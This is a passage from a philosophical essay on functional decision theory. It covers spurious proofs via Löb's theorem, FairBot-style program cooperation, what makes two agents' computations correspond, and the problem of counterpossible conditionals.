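3. So if S is provable, S is true. Anyone with the two programs' code can prove this in arithmetic, so arithmetic proves □S → S.
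4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves S.
5. The agent finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent takes the $5 because it can prove that the $10 would be worth nothing, and it can prove that only because it takes the $5. More thinking time doesn't help, since the agent goes wrong precisely when it has enough time to find the proof. Experience doesn't help either, since the agent never takes the $10 and sees what happens.

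They admit that this agent is lopsided, because it takes the $10 only when it finds no proof. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, studies a more even-handed agent, which tries the possible payoffs for each act in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove would follow. It then takes the act with the highest recorded payoff. Benson-Tilsen gives the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any statement is provable, so it never misses a proof.

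He proves that the agent's choice depends only on the true payoffs and on which payoff it tries first for each act. By his rule, the agent takes the $5 bill if the first payoff it tries for the $10 bill is less than $5 and less than the first payoff it tries for the $5 bill. Suppose it first tries $0 for the $10 bill and $5 for the $5 bill. If it were provable that the agent does not take the $10, then "if it takes the $10, it gets $0" would also be provable, because anything follows from a false assumption. The agent would then record $0 for the $10 bill and take the $5. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that the agent does not take the $10. An agent that first tries $10 for both bills takes the $10.

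Checking whether the agent's beliefs are true won't catch the mistake. Another comment on Slepnev's post describes a world where act 1 yields 1,000 and act 2 yields 5. Somebody assures the agent that if it takes act 1 it will get 1, and if it takes act 2 it will get 5. The agent takes act 2 and gets 5, so both assurances are true, the first because the agent never takes act 1. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that accepts proofs from outside and checks them. A malicious supplier can mislead this agent even with a valid proof.

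### Doing whatever one proves one won't do

Vladimir Nesov proposed a remedy that its users call "playing chicken with the universe". Slepnev built it into a new version of his agent in 2011, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. This agent also has an oracle, and it works as follows:

1. If the formal system proves that the agent will not output some act *a*, output *a* at once.
2. Otherwise, for each act *a*, find a payoff *u* such that the system proves "if the agent outputs *a*, the world outputs *u*".
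3. Output the act with the highest *u*.

If the system is sound, the agent never carries out the first step. A proof that it won't do *a* would make it do *a*, so the system would have proved something false. The system therefore cannot prove that the agent leaves the $10, which rules out any misleading argument that depends on such a proof.

The rule also lets Slepnev prove that the agent one-boxes. The world's code yields a proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If the system also proved that one-boxing pays $42, it would follow that the agent doesn't one-box. The first step would then make the agent one-box, so the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore proves only one payoff for each act.

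Benson-Tilsen finds the remedy unattractive because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. He adds that an agent able to edit its own code might delete the rule. Yet he also proves that, for agents of the kind he studies, the only search order that guarantees the best act, whatever the true payoffs are, tries the highest conceivable payoff first for every act. This has the same effect as Nesov's rule, because a proof that the agent won't perform an act becomes a proof that the act yields that payoff. It is less clear how to adapt the rule for an agent that works with probabilities. The obvious adaptation is to perform any act that has probability zero, but in one framework this may only raise the probability from zero to an infinitesimal.

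The rule also fails to block some misleading conditionals. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which act 2 pays 5. Act 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes act 1 if Peano arithmetic proves that act 1 pays 10, and otherwise takes act 2. Nearly every mathematician thinks Peano arithmetic is consistent, so we would naturally say that the agent would get 10 by taking act 1.

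Arithmetic proves instead that if the agent takes act 1, it gets 0. Suppose the agent takes act 1. Then there is a proof that act 1 pays 10. Arithmetic also proves that the agent takes act 1, so it proves that the payoff is 10, and therefore that arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system proves its own consistency, so arithmetic is inconsistent and act 1 pays 0. Nesov's rule doesn't prevent this, because the misleading conditional can be proved without proving that the agent won't take act 1, which arithmetic, if consistent, never proves.

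Slepnev acknowledged that nobody could say exactly what distinguishes a silly conditional from a serious one. In his model, he avoids the question for the agent's own acts by keeping "determinism … just out of the formal system's reach".

### What Soares and Fallenstein concluded

Soares and Fallenstein's "Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings" examines proof search and graphs with a node for the agent's algorithm, like those FDT uses. They think such a graph is much harder to construct than an ordinary causal one. It requires identifying every place where the world runs the agent's algorithm, even if an opponent has written it in a different programming language or disguised it. Finding exact copies would not be enough, because an opponent might do what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, or might rely on an imperfect model of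 the agent. We would also need to know how changing the agent's node affects algorithms like these, and nobody has a general account of that.

With proof search, nobody has to find the agent in the world program in advance, because a proof about the program's output has to account for the agent even if it appears there in a disguised form. Soares and Fallenstein's version takes the outcomes from best to worst, checks each act in turn, and returns the first act that provably leads to the outcome. In their twin dilemma, the outcomes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0. Neither act provably yields 3, since the twin always matches the agent. The agent then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates. Because it starts from the best outcome, it avoids the $5 mistake when it evaluates its own acts.

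Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a longer treatment of the same material, nevertheless call proof search "still ultimately unsatisfactory". Their main objection is that it identifies the best act only when there is a proof that the act leads to a good outcome. There may be no such proof if the world involves chance, or if other agents are searching for proofs about the agent. They accept that proof search needs an oracle, because they want to define the best choice rather than write a practical program.

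The agent's ability to predict others can also hurt it. In a game Slepnev devised, a human and the agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human knows only that the agent is a very good predictor, so he writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1.

The objection they consider larger is about programs other than the one doing the search. Take a program that always outputs "Low", in a world where "High" is worth 3, "Med" is worth 2 and "Low" is worth 1. We ask the proof searcher which output would have been best. Arithmetic proves that the program doesn't output "Med", so it also proves that if the program outputs "Med", the outcome is 3. If the searcher considers "Med" before "High", it answers "Med".

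This program may seem never to have had a choice, and Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is an agent. Having only one possible output can't be what excludes the rock, because the same is true of any deterministic program. They end by asking which laws of logic an algorithm would violate if it gave an output it doesn't give, and they say it is not clear that such questions are meaningful. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* similarly concludes that the proof method captures the intended kind of supposition only some of the time.

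### Cooperation between different programs

Their worry about foreign programming languages has an answer in a restricted setting. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma that economists and computer scientists have studied since the 1980s, each player is a program that can read the other's source code. An early solution was a program that cooperates if and only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two copies of it cooperate, and no other program can exploit it. But as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, it will defect against a copy that differs only by an irrelevant comment.

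A program could instead simulate its opponent to see what it does. But if the opponent does the same, each simulation contains another and neither program finishes.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) replace simulation with proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if there is a proof in arithmetic that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If arithmetic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although it might seem that each would wait for the other and both would defect. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Slepnev.

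Suppose different people wrote the two FairBots. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The second program cooperates if it is provable that the first does, so □A → B. In the same way, □B → A.
2. Together these give (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each part, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
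4. From steps 2 and 3, □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable, so both programs cooperate.

In the $5 case, the same theorem led the agent to choose badly, because proving that the $10 was worthless would have made that statement true. Here, a proof that the players cooperate would lead them to do so, which benefits both.

The result depends on what each program does when it finds no proof. If each program instead cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects, both defect, so they do worse than two FairBots even though they cooperate by default. The same five steps prove this, with A and B now standing for the two programs' defecting.

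The derivation doesn't require the two FairBots to share code. They can be written in different programming languages and encode proofs as numbers in different ways. They can even search for proofs in formal systems that contradict each other, as long as both systems prove everything that some suitable shared system proves. For example, one FairBot may use arithmetic with the added axiom that arithmetic is consistent, and the other may use arithmetic with the added axiom that it isn't.

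The two programs need not compute the same function. FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, even though it would gain more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot defects against the unconditional cooperator but still cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots. The extra proof requires a stronger system, arithmetic plus the axiom that arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against a constant defector because there is no proof that the defector cooperates, and proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent.

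Yudkowsky and Soares defined subjunctive dependence as a relation between systems that compute the same function. FairBot and PrudentBot compute different functions, since they treat the unconditional cooperator differently. Each one's cooperation is still linked to the other's, because each responds to what is provable about the other. Two calculators, by contrast, can agree about a sum although neither contains information about the other.

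Real programs have no oracles, but a FairBot that checks every proof up to some length also cooperates with other such FairBots if the limit is high enough. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* gives a version of Löb's theorem for these limited agents. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also uses Löb's theorem to show that a pair of FairBots is stable, meaning that neither player gains by switching to another program. This is because FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

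Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results show that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas. Their players exchange source code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations. Barasz and colleagues say that people's ability to read each other is only very slightly analogous to this exchange.

### Whether the search makes the theorem true

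A constructivist may conclude from these cases that some logical facts are as they are because of how agents reason. It is a theorem of arithmetic that the two FairBots cooperate, and the only facts about them used in the proof are how each responds to proofs about the other. If they looked for proofs of defection instead, it would be a theorem that they defect. In Benson-Tilsen's model, whether it is a theorem that the agent leaves the $10 depends on the order in which the agent considers payoffs. The sum of 6288 and 1048 does not seem to depend on an agent's reasoning in this way.

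The realist can accept that "because" and still deny that the agents made anything true. A FairBot that looks for proofs of defection is a different program with a different theorem about it. Both were theorems before anyone ran either program. A commenter on Slepnev's first post makes this point about Newcomb's problem. When the agent proves that one-boxing yields the million and then one-boxes, it in effect concludes that the million was there "in the first place".

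FairBot's definition supports the realist more than the word "search" suggests. The original FairBot cooperates if a proof exists, whether or not anyone finds it. Nobody could run this version, because it would have to check infinitely many proofs before defecting, but we can work out in five lines of logic what two of them would do. The limited FairBot does carry out a search, but its code and its limit already determine what the search will find. So the proof of cooperation doesn't depend on the programs actually reasoning. Their reasoning would matter only given a further thesis, such as the intuitionists' view that mathematical truth consists in proof.

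The constructivist might look instead for a gap in the logical facts that reasoning could fill, but the definitions of the two programs leave no such gap. Barasz and colleagues remark that before one sees the proof, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem compatible with the definition of FairBot. Both would be compatible if each program cooperated exactly when the other did, and something else would then have to decide between them. But FairBot's condition concerns what is provable. By a standard result in the logic of provability, if a sentence must be equivalent to a condition that mentions it only inside "it is provable that …", then any two sentences that meet this requirement are provably equivalent, so the programs' definitions allow only one outcome.

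That is a serious problem for the constitutive reading, since this was a promising place to find an incomplete logical fact. The explanatory reading does better, because we can explain why the FairBots cooperate by describing what they look for and how they respond to it. Even in the $5 case, which sounds circular, the explanation runs in one direction. The code of the agent and the world, together with Löb's theorem, explains why S is provable. The provability of S explains why the agent takes the $5, which in turn explains why the $10 half of S is true.

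## What makes two agents' computations correspond

The link between two FairBots is fairly clear, since each responds to what is provable about the other. It is less clear for the twins, who never see each other's source code, and for the predictor in Newcomb's problem, who may have only a rough idea of how the agent thinks. Under FDT, the agent should still treat the twin's move and the prediction as varying with her own conclusion. "Correspondence" here means whatever relation would justify this. Its nature determines how far the agent's influence extends and whether functions or the connections among agents are more fundamental.

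### Two pictures of the link

Defenders of FDT usually say that two agents' computations are linked through an abstract function. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, for instance, treats agents as instances of a decision algorithm. On this shared-function picture, two agents' outputs match because each matches the function's output, just as two readers agree about a novel's ending because each agrees with the book.

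In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares mention that one could say the agents "depend upon *each other*" instead of positing a logical object that both implement.

The two pictures give the same advice but explain the match between the twins differently. On the shared-function picture, they match because the agent and her twin both compute a certain function. That function would have had the same output even if the twin had never existed, so the connection between the agents derives from the function. On the mutual-dependence picture, the connection is basic, and "their function" may be only a way of summarizing it. The logician Gottlob Frege discussed a similar reversal in 1884. One can say that two lines are parallel because they have the same direction, or one can start from parallel lines and introduce "direction" as a name for what they have in common.

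The view that correspondences help to make logical facts requires the mutual-dependence picture, because if the function already has its output, the correspondences can only reflect it. But the mutual-dependence picture is not enough to establish that view, since agents may depend on each other because of ordinary facts about their code, as FairBots do. It also explains less than the shared-function picture. If two calculators on opposite sides of the universe agree about a sum, the shared-function picture explains why, whereas the mutual-dependence picture seems to take the agreement as given.

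The idea of a shared function fits predictors less well than twins, because a predictor has only a model of the agent's function. Yudkowsky and Soares allow this model to be anything from a computer simulation to some notes on scratch paper. They say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence but doesn't eliminate it. However, they don't explain how to measure the weakening, or how rough the notes can be before the agent should ignore them.

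### Four tests, from strict to loose

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and who fills the box according to the agent's nationality. The table shows whether this predictor, an exact twin, a faithful simulation and a human who is good at reading people each correspond to the agent on four possible tests.

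| Test | Exact twin | Faithful simulation | Shrewd human | Nationality predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical code | Yes | Only if it runs a copy of her program | No | No |
| Same function, whatever the code | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Same output on the relevant inputs | Yes | Yes | When the guess is right | When the guess is right |
| Informative correlation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Requiring identical code is too strict. A simulation of an agent written in another programming language would then not correspond to the agent's computation, even if it never made a mistake, and it would be odd for the agent to take both boxes because it learned which language the predictor had used.

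Two programs compute the same function if they give the same output for every possible input. Bubble sort and quicksort, for example, take different steps but put any list of numbers in the same order. The translated simulation passes this test, but a simulation that is perfect on Newcomb's problem and errs only on questions about chess fails it. The shrewd human also fails, because they can judge how the agent will act today but couldn't work out what she would do in every situation.

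One could say that two agents' computations correspond if they merely give the same output on the relevant inputs. If the only relevant input is the problem the agent now faces, this test is too easy to pass, because a stone with "one-box" painted on it matches any agent who one-boxes. Whether the stone matches her depends on what she chooses, so the test can't help her choose. She needs to know whether the prediction would still match if she chose differently, which is the counterpossible question the test was meant to avoid.

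Comparing a predictor with an agent over a wider range of inputs helps show whether their computations correspond. Suppose the transparent box held $990,000 instead of $1,000. A follower of FDT who trusted the predictor's 99% record would then take both boxes, because two-boxing would be worth $1,000,000 and one-boxing only $990,000. A simulation would predict this, and a shrewd human probably would too, but the nationality predictor would make the same prediction as before. This test doesn't require imagining anything impossible, since the box could have held a different sum. It provides evidence of correspondence but not proof, because a process could match the agent for every sum but one.

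Informative correlation is the loosest of the four tests and the one EDT uses. As MacAskill points out, a predictor only has to do better than chance to create a Newcomb problem. With the usual payoffs, an evidential theorist takes one box if the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. The smoking lesion also passes this test, which is a problem for FDT because its defenders want the agent to smoke.

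In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) considers excluding the lesion by having the agent count only correlations between her algorithm and other algorithms. A lesion isn't an algorithm, so she would ignore it and smoke. But suppose the lesion itself is harmless, and some algorithm checks who has it, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. The agent would now have to count the correlation and refrain from smoking, although smoking would do her no more harm than before.

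MacAskill thinks the stricter tests are no better for FDT. A predictor might rely on the agent's past behaviour, or might paint the transparent box her favourite colour, knowing that she will struggle to leave it behind. Most ways of predicting a choice don't involve running anything like the agent's algorithm. If FDT requires the predictor to run such an algorithm, it recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though the appeal of one-boxing was a main reason for adopting FDT. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, suggested to MacAskill that FDT could accept two-boxing in these cases. MacAskill replies that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made the prediction.

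The predictor's method may not matter to an evidential theorist's case for one-boxing, but a functional theorist has good reason to care about it. If a follower of FDT knows that the predictor goes by nationality, she takes both boxes, as she would if it went by eye colour. One commenter on MacAskill's post, who works at MIRI, says that the agent should ask whether the predictor is using features that she can control. She can't control her nationality. Past behaviour is a less clear case, because her earlier choices were outputs of her decision function on similar inputs, and a predictor who extrapolates from them knows something about that function without running it.

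### The foreign calculator

MacAskill has a more fundamental objection, which would apply even if everyone agreed that correspondence means running the same algorithm. He imagines a calculator from a foreign land that is like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. For 6288 + 1048 it displays −7336.

Perhaps the minus sign means there what it means here. Then the foreign calculator works out the sum and gives the negative of the answer, so it runs a different algorithm. Or perhaps people there write a minus sign in front of positive numbers. In that case it runs the same algorithm as ours and only the notation differs. MacAskill thinks that there are just two physical processes, and no deeper fact about which description is correct. His argument against FDT goes like this:

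1. What FDT recommends depends on whether the predictor runs the agent's algorithm, or a representation of it.
2. A physical process runs a particular algorithm only under some interpretation of its inputs and outputs.
3. The choice of interpretation is arbitrary.
4. So there is no objective fact about whether the predictor runs the agent's algorithm.
5. So it is indeterminate what FDT recommends. Under one interpretation the agent should one-box, and under another she should two-box.

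A defender could reply with a theory of when a physical process carries out a computation. MacAskill observes that almost all such theories rely on a mapping from physical states to computational states, and there can be many such mappings. One process may therefore run many algorithms at once. Some part of the US economy might happen to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm. If so, she would have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined a different output, even though the economy has nothing to do with her choice between the boxes.

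The calculators support the second premise better than the conclusion. A predictor has to interpret a simulation's output, because he must either fill the box or leave it empty. Suppose the simulation reverses its labels, so that it displays "two-box" when the agent would one-box. If the predictor knows this, he fills the box when she would one-box. If he doesn't, he fills it when she would two-box, and she should take both boxes if she knows of his mistake. She cares which of her choices goes with a full box, and that doesn't depend on how anybody interprets the symbols.

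The economy is a harder case, because a contrived mapping can match the states of almost anything to the steps of almost any calculation. One reader of Bentham's Bulldog's essay recommends the philosopher David Chalmers's stricter theory, which requires a system to reproduce the detailed causal structure of the computation. The reader thinks the economy would then have to contain something close to a full simulation of a human brain. If it did, the reader would accept that a decision could slightly affect the economy without causing the change. Bentham's Bulldog still doesn't see how defecting in a dilemma could make any difference to the economy, even if something in the economy corresponded to it.

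Demski replies to MacAskill that other decision theories have similar problems. EDT, for instance, has trouble when the agent is a computer program that can prove too much about its own actions. This is a fair point about EDT, but it doesn't make FDT's advice more determinate.

### Where the advice changes

MacAskill also argues that there is no sharp line between a statistical regularity and a prediction. Suppose a physical condition, S, tends to make people one-box and also causes money to be in the opaque box. Nobody is predicting anything, so FDT recommends two-boxing. Now suppose S affects the money through another person, who examines the agent, sees that S will make her one-box, and puts the money in. MacAskill presumes that a follower of FDT would now want to one-box. He asks why it should matter so much that the influence passes through a person, who might barely understand what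 they are doing.

One can also imagine a series of cases in which S itself gradually becomes more complicated, until it is as sophisticated as a predictor. At some point in the series, a tiny change in S's physical make-up would change FDT's advice from two-boxing to one-boxing, which MacAskill finds very implausible.

The commenter from MIRI denies that adding a person makes a difference. S is still a fact about the agent that doesn't depend on her decision, so she should two-box no matter who looks at S. This seems right, but it doesn't help with the series in which S turns into a predictor. For that series, the commenter answers that good decisions often change abruptly. If the price of one hotel rises a penny at a time, a traveller should at some point switch to another.

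However, at that point the two hotels are about equally good, so it hardly matters which the traveller picks. If correspondence is all-or-nothing, FDT's recommendation changes when a great deal is at stake. One-boxing costs the agent $1,000 just before the change and gains her nearly $1,000,000 just after it. The hotel comparison works only if correspondence comes in degrees, or if the agent is unsure whether it holds, so that the difference in value between her options can shrink gradually to zero before the recommendation changes.

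### An identical twin who defects

Bentham's Bulldog repeats MacAskill's calculator argument and adds that FDT rules out the obvious ways of answering it. Two algorithms can't count as the same just because their outputs always match, since FDT distinguishes a shared algorithm from a mere correlation. Even if two methods of prediction agreed every time, it could matter to a follower of FDT which one the predictor had used. Nor should sameness depend on irrelevant similarities, such as whether two people make the same jokes. He doesn't think that anything suitable is left. (He also doubts that there are facts about how other functions would differ if one's own did, which is a separate problem.)

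His conclusion that it is unclear what FDT recommends in every standard thought experiment is too strong, because exact twins pass all four tests in the table, and so FDT recommends that they cooperate whichever test is right. The difficulty is with agents who are not exact twins. Another participant in these debates thinks FDT is well defined for near-perfect predictors and near-exact duplicates, but much less so for human-level predictors and for players who are merely similar. Someone else guesses that the logical correlation between human beings is minimal, in which case a logical decision theory would give people much the same advice as CDT.

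Bentham's Bulldog also describes a paradox. Suppose that an agent's twin has been psychologically identical to her at every moment up to their prisoner's dilemma, and that the twin defects. If the agent defects too, they are running the same algorithm, so she should have cooperated. If she cooperates, they are running different algorithms, so she should have defected. He specifies that she doesn't know what the twin does, since an agent who responds to her twin's choice arguably isn't running the same algorithm as the twin. He is asking what she has most reason to do given all the facts, including those she doesn't know.

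The paradox arises only if the two players' choices on this occasion determine whether their algorithms are the same. On the stricter tests, that is determined before either player chooses. If both are deterministic and run the same program on the same input, they will make the same choice. If they follow FDT, both will cooperate, so the identical twin who defects cannot exist. If chance plays a part, one may cooperate while the other defects, but then they correspond imperfectly and the agent should take that into account. The example is a good reason not to define correspondence by the output on a single occasion, but it doesn't show that every definition leads to paradox.

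### Proving a correspondence

A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay suggests that the agent can ask whether knowing one program's output would help her work out the other's, without having to define "same algorithm". The test is no use for a calculator, because we can easily find its output ourselves. But an agent who is still deliberating doesn't yet know her own output, so she can suppose that it is cooperation and see what follows.

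The commenter's example is a prisoner's dilemma between two programs that follow FDT. The agent is in a red room and her twin is in a blue one. The agent's program is in the programming language C. Her twin's is in an imaginary language, c, which is identical except that capital and small letters have swapped meanings. The agent reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that FDT cooperates in my situation. Then there is a complete record of the steps by which it reaches that result.
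2. If I swap "red" and "blue" throughout the record, every step is still legitimate. So FDT would also cooperate if I were in the blue room and my twin were in the red one.
3. Translating a program from C into c never changes what it does. So FDT also cooperates when it is written in c and runs in the blue room, which is my twin's situation.
4. So if I cooperate, we both cooperate. By the same reasoning, if I defect, we both defect. I should therefore cooperate.

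This deals with MacAskill's foreign notation, because the agent proves that the difference in notation doesn't matter. She also doesn't need to define "algorithm". But the second step is valid only if the program treats the two colours alike. A program that broke ties in favour of blue might reach a different result after the swap. The method works best for programs that are nearly copies, since a shrewd human's impression of the agent doesn't follow from her program's steps in this way. The method is also vulnerable to the kind of spurious proof that misled the agent in the $5 case.

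### Pragmatic FDT

A more ambitious reply appeared in July 2026, a few days after Bentham's Bulldog's essay. Its author, who claims to be "just barely" a published academic decision theorist, calls the proposal "pragmatic" FDT. The idea is to stop asking whether two algorithms are really the same. Two processes count as equivalent if someone can find a way of relabelling the inputs and outputs of one so that it matches the other. The relabelling must be invertible, meaning that one can always translate back. In symbols, a process *g* is equivalent to a process *f* if:

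*g* = φ ∘ *f* ∘ φ⁻¹

Here φ (the Greek letter phi) is the relabelling, φ⁻¹ reverses it, and the small circles mean that one carries out the operations in order from right to left. So one takes an input to *g*, translates it into an input to *f*, works out what *f* does with it and translates the answer back. For MacAskill's calculators, φ leaves the inputs alone and reverses the sign of every output:

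| Keys pressed | Our calculator (*f*) | Its answer after relabelling | Foreign calculator (*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6288 + 1048 | 7336 | −7336 | −7336 |
| 5 − 8 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 × 3 | 6 | −6 | −6 |

The last two columns agree, so the calculators are equivalent, whatever the foreign manufacturer meant by a minus sign. The formula also fits the mutual-dependence picture better than the shared-function picture, because it relates the two processes directly, without specifying which abstract function both of them actually compute.

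An agent who follows pragmatic FDT decides in four steps. The figures below are for Newcomb's problem, with an agent who initially expects to two-box and thinks it 90% likely that the predictor simulated her.

1. *Baseline.* She works out what CDT recommends and how much it is worth. She thinks there is a 1% chance that the box is full, so CDT recommends two-boxing, which is worth $11,000.
2. *Search.* She looks for parts of the world that probably match her own decision process under some relabelling. She finds the simulation, and gives the match a probability of 90%.
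3. *Evaluate.* She looks for the policy that would be best if choosing it also settled what the matching process does, and allows for the chance that there is no match. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 if the match is real and $10,000 if it isn't, so its expected value is 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $10,000 = $901,000.
4. *Adopt or default.* If the best policy is worth more than the baseline, the match is "exploitable" and she adopts that policy. Otherwise she does what CDT recommends. Here she one-boxes.

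The search uses ordinary methods for checking whether two systems do the same thing. The same code can behave differently on two machines because of hardware faults or timing differences, and engineers know how to look for such problems. When nobody can see inside a system, one can test it on many inputs and look for one where it behaves differently from the agent. The match may be partial. Two negotiators from the same culture might respond alike to a very low offer but have little else in common.

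This also answers the worry about the US economy. Some contrived mapping may match the economy to the agent's algorithm, but no one has found a mapping that an agent could use to her advantage, so she can ignore that possibility until someone does.

Pragmatic FDT recommends two-boxing when the predictor relies on a gene that correlates with two-boxing, even if the correlation is 99.9%. To establish a match, we would need to see the gene change with the agent's decision. Nobody sees a past simulation change with her decision either, but the randomized trials that the author recommends could distinguish the simulation from the gene. In such a trial, an experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to give people a strong reason to one-box or to two-box before the predictor examines them. A good simulation will take the new reason into account, so its predictions will depend on the toss, whereas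 a genetic test will give the same results as before. The trial shows whether the prediction responds to the considerations that move the agent, without supposing anything impossible.

MacAskill's worry about abrupt changes also becomes less serious, at least when the agent is unsure whether there is a match. In the Newcomb example, one-boxing overtakes the baseline once she thinks a match is about 0.1% likely, and at that point the two options are worth the same to her, as with the hotels. The author readily admits that the advice may change more than once as predictors and agents become more sophisticated. The agent two-boxes against a nationality predictor and one-boxes against a simulator. If she becomes able to tell whether she is in the simulation, she one-boxes when she is and two-boxes when she isn't.

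The author says that she should usually two-box against a shrewd human, because gut instinct is a limited guide to what she will do. This is hard to reconcile with the third step. She accepts that her decision process is really connected to such a person's prediction. With $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in the other, even a slight chance that the prediction tracks her decision should make her one-box.

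Pragmatic FDT also relies on counterpossibles, although its author claims to ignore them. In the third step, the agent assumes that choosing her own policy also sets the policy of the matching process. If both processes are deterministic, all but one of the policies she considers are impossible for both. The author accepts that an agent following the theory acts as if she could intervene on *f* and φ ∘ *f* ∘ φ⁻¹ together, and that she would fail against a predictor who rewarded agents for choosing their second-best option. The proposal gives a practical way to decide which processes to include in the supposition, but it doesn't explain what the supposition means.

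### What an agent treats as hers to settle

On MacAskill's view, whether two processes correspond depends on how they are interpreted. On the pragmatic view, whether an agent should act on a correspondence depends on her ability to find it, and the author accepts that agents with different abilities may legitimately decide differently. Which facts an agent treats as hers to settle therefore also depends on an interpretation, on the first view, or on her abilities, on the second.

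Suppose two agents each face a predictor who has run a perfect simulation of them in an obscure programming language. The first agent recognizes the code as a simulation of her, so she treats the prediction as settled by her reasoning and takes only one box. The second can't make sense of the code, so she treats the prediction as a fixed fact about the past and takes both boxes.

The correspondence holds despite the second agent's ignorance. The simulation of her can't make sense of the code either, so it also takes both boxes, and the predictor leaves the million out. Her decision matches the prediction as closely as the first agent's does. Whether φ ∘ *f* ∘ φ⁻¹ equals *g* doesn't depend on anyone having discovered φ. The two agents differ in how they reason about the match, and therefore in what they do.

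How we interpret a machine doesn't change the arithmetical facts either. If we read the foreign calculator's minus sign in our way, its display gives the negative of 6288 + 1048. If we read it in the foreign way, the display gives the sum. Our reading affects which arithmetical fact we take the display to represent, but the sum is 7336 under either reading. Similarly, people might disagree about whether a predictor's machine computes the agent's decision function or some other function, while agreeing on what each function outputs.

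A realist can therefore accept everything MacAskill says about interpretation and still hold that every function has its output independently of what anyone thinks. Concluding that logical facts are themselves relative requires the further premise that a decision function's output is nothing more than what the corresponding agents conclude. The mutual-dependence picture is compatible with that premise, but neither the calculator example nor the search for relabellings supports it.

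## Supposing that a necessary truth is false

Even an agent who knows exactly which processes match her own must compare her options. If her decision function in fact outputs one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, she has to judge conditionals such as "if my function had output two-boxing, box B would be empty", whose "if" clause is not true in any possible situation.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider this difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians comfortably reason about claims like "the twin prime conjecture is false", although either that claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. So people can explore a claim without knowing whether it is true. But mathematicians abandon a supposition once they derive a contradiction from it, whereas a follower of FDT needs to use the supposition to decide what to do even if it is contradictory. Whether she can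 depends on what makes a conditional with a contradictory antecedent true.

### Why the usual account gives no ranking

The standard account of "if A were so, B would be so" comes from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. The conditional is true if B holds in all the worlds where A holds that are most similar to ours. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" is true if the match lights in all the worlds where I strike it and as little else as possible is different.

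If A is impossible, there are no worlds in which A holds, so C trivially holds in all of them. This makes "if A were true, C would be true" true for every impossible A. Philosophers call such conditionals counterpossibles, and the view that they are all true vacuism. For example, suppose the agent's function necessarily outputs one-boxing. Vacuism then implies that if the function had output two-boxing, box B would be both empty and full.

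Alexander Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), writes FDT's formula as a sum over states of the world. For each state, the agent takes the probability that the state would obtain if her function had a certain output, and multiplies it by the utility of that output in that state. She then adds up the results. One-boxing, which is what her function really outputs, is worth $990,000 as before. For two-boxing, "box B would be full" and "box B would be empty" both get probability 1, so the total is $1,001,000 + $1,000 = $1,002,000. This is higher than the figure for one-boxing, but it doubles to $2,004,000 if she also distinguishes rainy states from dry ones, because she then has four states with probability 1 each. The formula can't rank her options, since the total for two-boxing depends on how she divides up the states.

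In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz uses mathematical practice to raise the same problem. To prove that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one, multiplies all the primes together and adds one, which gives a prime larger than all of them. Mathematicians accept "if A were the case, B would be the case" whenever B follows from A, even when B is a contradiction. Everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so if one were true, box B would be empty, would contain a million and would contain a round square. Schwarz says that FDT is doomed if supposition works like this.

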